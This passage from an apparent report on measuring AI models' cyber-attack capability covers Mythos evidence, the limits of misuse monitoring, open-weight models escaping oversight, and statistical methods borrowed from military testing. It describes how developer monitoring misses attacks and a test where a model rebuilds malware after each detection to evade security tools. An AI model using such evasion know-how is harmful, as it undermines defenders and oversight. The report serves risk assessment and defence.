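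### What the public evidence on Mythos showed

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined benchmark scores with reports from Glasswing's users. It assessed finding flaws and exploiting known ones separately because the evidence for the two is very different.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The sceptics who had called the two models equally good were relying on tests of an early Mythos checkpoint or on benchmarks where both models were already near the maximum score.

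Most of the evidence on finding flaws came from the field. Among 21 major organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. Higher spending may explain part of this rise, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing. The May figure is 3.62 times the average, so if organisations had tripled their spending on the search, they would have found only about 20 percent more flaws per dollar. Nobody has published how much spending actually rose, so the model's contribution remains unclear.

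The users' reports were mixed. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, got five findings, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. There may have been little left to find, because curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world and several AI tools had already examined it.

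Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation. Its advantage over earlier models in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and rated the severity of flaws more accurately. This could still matter a lot in practice because it saves reviewers so much time.

A fairer comparison would give Mythos and an older model the same programs to search and the same budget. Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but it wasn't designed to make that comparison.

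### Is monitoring a test?

Monitoring after release can reasonably be called continued testing. It is more realistic than any cyber range because it covers the version customers use, with its safeguards on, and attackers choose their own targets, tools and budgets. Developers also act on the results. The military's requirement to evaluate attack tools with operational data suggests that evaluation shouldn't end when a tool enters service.

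Monitoring after release differs from testing because nobody plans the trials. A tester who runs a model ten times on a cyber range knows how often it failed, but a developer's logs mix attempts by beginners, experts and people who gave up after an hour. The developer may also see Claude write a phishing email without learning whether anyone fell for it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, in which case each company sees only part of it.

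Undetected attacks are a bigger problem. Suppose that monitoring has a 30 percent chance of catching any one operation. If five groups had misused Fable or Mythos, the chance of missing all of them would be

$$(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.17.$$

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on these models. This is encouraging, but how much so depends on the company's detection rate, which nobody outside it knows. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, and they had less time to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic had to disable both for a time in June.

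Investigators who work for the victims could help estimate how many attacks the developer's monitoring misses. Suppose they find 30 attacks that used a certain model, and the developer had already spotted 12 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 40 percent. If the developer found 40 attacks in total, the true number would be about 100, including 42 that neither group found. The real total could be higher, because careless attackers are easier for both groups to catch. Investigators also can't always tell which model an attacker used.

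Google is unusually well placed to make such a comparison because it runs both an AI model, Gemini, and an incident response business, Mandiant. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on data from Gemini and on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins.

The developer also decides what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new rather than typical, and Martin noted that the report gives no figures on the overall scale of misuse. David Agranovich, a former National Security Council official who now works at Google, defended Anthropic on the grounds that the public knew about these attacks only because the company had investigated them. He warned that companies would stop sharing such information unless someone encouraged or required them to. If reporting misuse mainly brings bad publicity,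 a company that investigates less will appear safer.

On balance, monitoring supplies evidence for follow-on testing but isn't an operational test, because it lacks planned trials and an independent evaluator. The Department of War makes a similar distinction in Manual 5000.103, where continuous monitoring data helps testers plan tests but doesn't replace them.

The GTG-20006 case could be the basis for a proper test. Independent testers could install current security products on a range, let a model rebuild its malware after each detection, and count how often the rebuilt malware went undetected. They could also open ordinary accounts and use the model to attack a consenting organisation's network without warning the developer's monitoring team. The share of these attacks that the team caught would be a direct estimate of its detection rate, at least for attackers who behave like the testers.

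### Why open-weight models largely escape monitoring

All of this depends on the developer running the model. Once the weights are public, an attacker can run a copy on private machines, where the developer can't see the requests. As AISI explains, the developer also can't add a classifier to every copy. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can monitor how they use it, but an attacker can avoid such companies.

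AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. This is therefore also an estimate of how long monitoring can cover the most advanced abilities. The low and high figures come from different kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on the 32-step range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the range comparison less because it has few ranges. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

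If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against this kind of prediction because its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight developers can match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) states the pessimistic view bluntly. Uren interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful AI hacking tools from malicious users. That may be true in the long run, but the delay gave Glasswing's members time to fix their software.

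Evidence about open-weight misuse has to come mainly from victims. Incident responders can recover malware and scripts from a compromised network whether or not the attacker's model was open. But responders will usually see this evidence later than a developer would have seen the requests, and only if the victim notices the attack and asks for help.

Open-weight models are easier to retest. A developer can change or withdraw a closed model, but testers can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and try it in each new scaffold that criminals adopt, without asking its developer. They can then warn defenders about what the model can do.

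## Combining results from different stages

By the time a model reaches customers, its developer and several outside groups may have measured its cyber ability on different targets and sometimes with different checkpoints. A single estimate would help people choose safeguards, but dividing all the successes by all the attempts would make that estimate depend on how many tests of each kind people ran. Attempts on an undefended range take fewer resources than attempts against a live security team, so the less realistic results would usually outweigh the more realistic ones. Records of misuse after release don't fit this calculation because they rarely include failed attempts.

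Defence statisticians have worked for decades on combining results from different test stages, because operational tests rarely produce enough data on their own. The National Academies' *Assessing the IBCT/Stryker Operational Test in a Broad Context* repeats a 1998 conclusion that, for complex systems, a test with a reasonable budget and standard statistical measures often can't support the finding of effectiveness that the law requires.

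### The gap in the Stryker tests

The Stryker is a wheeled armored vehicle that the Army uses in ten versions, from troop carriers to ambulances. The Army required it to average 1,000 miles between "system aborts", breakdowns that take a vehicle out of service. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues analysed the 2003 tests of eight versions.

| Test | Miles driven | System aborts | Miles per abort |
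|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 192,793 | 131 | 1,472 |
| Operational | 66,749 | 68 | 982 |
| Simple pooling of both | 259,542 | 199 | 1,304 |

Pooling turns a result just below the requirement into one comfortably above it, because three quarters of the miles come from developmental tests with different drivers, roads and mission lengths. The operational result alone is also inconclusive, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 774 to 1,264 miles.

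In the raw figures, reliability fell by a third from developmental to operational testing. The mix of vehicles explains almost none of this, because the operational test would still have had about 46 aborts, instead of 68, if each version had broken down at its developmental rate. Operational runs were shorter, which probably explains some of the drop. In the model that Dickinson and colleagues fitted, a vehicle is more likely to break down soon after its last failure than later on, so shorter runs would contain more breakdowns per mile even if nothing else had changed. The model's estimate of operational reliability is 0.83 times developmental reliability, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 1.26. Under the model, there is about a 17 percent chance that the vehicles were no less reliable in the operational test. In a typical vehicle program, reliability drops by 20 to 50 percent.

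The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) presents a comparison of 44 major Army systems and says that developmental estimates of reliability are often too optimistic. It suggests four causes: highly trained users, no enemy, scripted events that the operators often know in advance, and simulation of some of the system's functions. Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, told the council's panel about a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still, ran on external power and had the contractor's technicians at the controls, and the turret accounted for 8 percent of the failure rate. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret accounted for 60.4 percent.

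Ellner suggests correcting the developmental results by reweighting them to match real use. If 10 percent of the test driving was on rough ground but 80 percent of the driving in real missions would be, analysts can count the rough-ground results more heavily. For the turret, reweighting raised the share from 8 to 23.9 percent, less than a third of the way to 60.4 percent. Reweighting can't add a kind of stress that the test never included, so it couldn't show how an AI model would perform against an active defender if the model had never faced one in testing.

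Dickinson and colleagues combine developmental and operational data in a model that estimates the difference between them. This helps most where operational data are scarce. The commander's version of the Stryker had one abort in 8,494 operational miles, so the usual method estimates 8,494 miles per abort, although no single vehicle of that type drove more than about 2,000 miles. The combined model estimates about 2,700, much closer to the developmental figure of about 2,200. The National Research Council encourages such work but calls it a difficult research problem and says only a few cases have been explored.

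### A 32-step attack

It is also tempting to measure a model's individual skills and calculate how often it would complete a whole attack. In an invented example, an attack has 32 steps, the model must complete all of them, and it completes each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is

$$p^{32}.$$

The chance of completing the whole attack is 52 percent if $p$ is 0.98, 19 percent if it is 0.95 and 3.4 percent if it is 0.90. A model with a $p$ of 0.98 therefore finishes the attack more than twice as often as one with a $p$ of 0.95, but a tester who measured the steps separately would need hundreds of trials of each step to tell the two models apart.

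Even a 3.4 percent success rate gives about a 50 percent chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts.

Both calculations assume independence, and shared causes of failure break that assumption. Suppose the model can exploit only one flaw, which 10 percent of networks have. It succeeds about a third of the time on those networks and never on the rest. A single attempt on a randomly chosen network still succeeds about 3.4 percent of the time. But 20 attempts on the same network have only about a 10 percent chance of success, because repetition doesn't help against the other 90 percent. An attacker who tries 20 different networks once each still has a 50 percent chance. Repeated runs on one range are therefore a poor guide to the chances of an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is.

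There is evidence that repeated runs tend to have the same outcome. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that in METR's tests of AI agents, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) accounts for this with a beta-binomial model, in which each pairing of model and task has its own success rate that stays the same across runs. Attempts can also affect each other directly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model saving time and money by building on the progress a different model had left on the same target.

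Estimating how often a model finishes an attempt from its average success rate per step, as if the steps were independent, can give too low a figure when one cause affects every step. Suppose an attempt has 32 steps and depends on a tool that works perfectly in half of the attempts, so that every step succeeds, and badly in the other half, so that each step succeeds 90 percent of the time. The average success rate per step is 95 percent, which gives an estimate of 19 percent, but the model finishes 52 percent of attempts. The estimate is too high when one step is much harder than the rest. If that step succeeds only 10 percent of the time and the other 31 succeed often enough to keep the average at 95 percent, the model finishes about 5 percent of attempts.

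Results from AISI's 32-step range weakly suggest that some steps are bottlenecks. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply a per-step success probability of $p \approx 0.976$ and complete attacks in about 46 percent of attempts. It completed three in ten. Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply complete attacks in about 22 percent of attempts, but it completed none. Either shortfall could easily be chance, but a few especially hard steps would produce the same pattern.

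Step success rates from short tests may also overestimate how often a model would complete the same steps in a long attack. Zhao ran four experiments with two open models on artificial tasks whose steps a program could check. In each experiment, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the models had to read. These weren't hacking tasks, but an agent in a long attack also has to keep track of more and more information.

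Testers can't determine from a curve of success against task length whether the last steps of an attack are easier for a model than the first. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant failure rate as a baseline, under which a model's chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length. Success on longer tasks declines more slowly than this baseline predicts, so Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can also produce this slower decline, because nearly all successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

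### What ten failures prove

If a model fails every one of $n$ independent attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its true success rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its success rate is 26 percent. A model with that success rate would fail all ten attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. At the same confidence level, ruling out a 3.4 percent success rate takes 86 consecutive failures, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299.

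The Stryker ambulance had the same problem in reverse. It drove 1,967 miles in the operational test without an abort, but the lower bound on its reliability was only 657 miles per abort, well short of the required 1,000.

A run of failures is even less informative when the failures share a cause. If a broken tool or a badly written prompt stopped the model in all ten attempts, the test is closer to one attempt than to ten, and one failure only lowers the upper bound on the success rate to 95 percent. Testers should find out why a model failed before they count the failures as evidence of safety.

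### Counting developmental results for less

Analysts can give developmental results partial weight instead of ignoring them or taking them at face value. In another invented example, a model succeeds in eight of ten attempts in a developmental test on an undefended range, and in one of five attempts in an operational test against a defended network with realistic users.

Before any testing, the analyst treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. Let $s_d$ and $s_o$ be the developmental and operational successes, $n_d$ and $n_o$ the numbers of attempts, and $w$ the weight of a developmental attempt relative to an operational one. The estimated mean success rate is

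$$\frac{1+s_o+w\,s_d}{2+n_o+w\,n_d}.$$

| Weight of a developmental attempt | Estimated mean | 95 percent interval | Chance that the true rate is above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full pooling) | 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.80 | 77% |
| 1/4 | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.73 | 31% |
| 0 (operational attempts only) | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 11% |

The choice of weight doubles the estimate. The uniform prior also raises the operational result from 20 to 29 percent because there are so few attempts.

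Full pooling is hard to defend here. If the two tests were equally difficult, chance would produce a split this favourable to the developmental test only about 5 percent of the time. Giving each developmental attempt less weight makes the bias grow more slowly with more attempts, but doesn't correct it. If the developers ran 100 developmental attempts and 80 succeeded, a weight of one quarter would give an estimate of 0.69, higher than full pooling gave with ten attempts. A cheap and unrealistic test can still outweigh the operational one if the developers run it often enough. Analysts can prevent this by capping the total weight of the developmental data or, better, by estimating the gap between the two tests, as Dickinson and colleagues did.

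*Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) describes a project that tried three methods on the Stryker data. The first fits a single model to both stages. In the second, the analyst sets a fixed discount. In the third, a "normalized power prior", the analyst estimates the discount along with the model's other parameters. This requires fewer assumptions but far more computation. It would also help little in the invented example, because 15 attempts provide almost no information about what the discount should be.

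### Justifying the discount

DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, guidance for Pentagon test planners, says that the weight given to earlier data should depend on how relevant they are. No formula can supply the right weight. The test plan should state where the earlier data came from and how the analysts will use them. The guidance also warns against giving those data so much weight that operational results can hardly change the answer. Choosing the weight in advance matters because anyone who has seen the table above can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

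The earlier results must at least come from the same system. Pooling AISI's results for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview gives a success rate of 45 percent on the 32-step range, which may be too high for the older checkpoint and too low for the newer one. If a developer has kept training a model, old failures should count for less than old successes, because the model has probably improved. Sieck and Krometis (2024) similarly discuss changing the prior assumptions as a system moves through testing in *A Framework for Using Priors in a Continuum of Testing*.

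The best justification for adjusting a developmental result to estimate operational performance would be a previously measured gap between the two. The National Research Council recommends keeping a database of developmental and operational reliability results for this purpose. AI testers could build a small one by running several older models on the same cyber range with and without active defenders. If the older models succeeded about a quarter as often against defenders, a tester could scale a new model's 80 percent success rate without defenders down to 20 percent. The new model might be unusually good at avoiding detection, though, so the tester would still need to run some attempts with it against defenders.

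For AI, the analysis also has to allow for performance in operational tests to be either higher or lower than in developmental ones. Freeman and Kerr mention that an analyst can require a statistical model's reliability estimates to be lower for operational tests. That may be reasonable for a truck, but a developer's cyber test can either overstate an AI model's ability or understate it, for example by setting a small token budget.

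When analysts have no measurements, they often ask experts. Griffiths and Thompson (2014) report in *A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations* that the Army's independent evaluator doesn't trust "expert opinion" in acquisition. The evaluator has been more interested in other data, since many new systems are upgrades of ones the Army has already tested. Expert opinion is also hard to trust in AI evaluation, because the people who know a developer's tests best usually work for the developer.

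Whatever weight the analyst chooses, they should repeat the calculation with other weights and publish the range of results. Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, did this for several methods on the Stryker data. They found the methods promising, but stressed that the results are only defensible if the assumptions are. Defensible assumptions would become more important under the proposal in *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* to count developmental evidence toward operational findings.

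### Why buyers and risk assessors should fear opposite errors

A military buyer mainly fears overestimating a weapon, because soldiers may then depend on something that doesn't work. Someone assessing the danger of an AI model should mainly fear underestimating it. In the invented example, ignoring the developmental successes gives an estimate of 0.29. That is prudent for a commander who might use the model in an attack, but it is the lowest estimate in the table, so it could falsely reassure a risk assessor.

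DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) compares two ways of setting up a test. In a "strict rejection test", evaluators assume that a system falls short of its requirement until the data show otherwise. In a "strict acceptance test", they assume that it meets the requirement until the data show that it falls well short. DOT&E recommends strict rejection tests for critical requirements and for safety equipment such as parachutes and body armor, partly because they give program managers a reason to support adequate testing. When a system is assumed to fall short, the manager wants enough testing to give it a fair chance of passing. When it is assumed to meet the requirement, less testing helps the manager, because a small test is unlikely to find convincing evidence of failure.

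If an AI evaluator copied the strict rejection test unchanged, the evaluator would assume that a model was a weak attacker until tests showed that it was a strong one. This would give the developer an incentive to limit the number of attempts, since a few attempts will probably not reveal much capability. To give the same protection as the original test, the evaluator has to treat the model as dangerous until tests show that it isn't.

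A weapon buyer and an AI risk assessor would also use opposite ends of a confidence interval. After one success in five operational attempts, the 95 percent lower bound on the true success rate is 1 percent and the upper bound is 66 percent. The buyer should plan for the lower bound and the risk assessor for the upper.

Military buyers and AI risk assessors also have to consider the harm of being too cautious. A buyer who demands too much proof leaves soldiers with older equipment, and a risk assessor who does so keeps a useful model from people defending their networks. Pentagon buyers have often tolerated the opposite error of keeping systems that fall short. According to the National Academies, half of 52 systems evaluated between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them.

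Suppose a risk assessor thinks that missing a dangerous model would cost $L_m$ and that restricting a harmless one would cost $L_f$. If $P$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, restricting it has the lower expected cost when

$$P > \frac{L_f}{L_f+L_m}.$$

For simplicity, call a model dangerous if it succeeds in more than half of its attempts, though a real assessor would probably choose a lower rate because attackers can retry. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, the assessor should restrict the model whenever $P$ is above 10 percent. The last column of the table gives $P$ as 77, 31 or 11 percent, depending on the weight, so the assessor should restrict the model in all three cases. A buyer who wants to be 90 percent sure that the model works more than half the time should turn it down in all three, because $P$ is always below 90 percent.

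In this example, arguing about the discount is a waste of time, and more operational attempts would be much more useful. If ten further attempts against the defended network all failed, $P$ would drop below 10 percent even with full pooling. The assessor could then relax the restrictions, provided the ten failures didn't all have the same cause.
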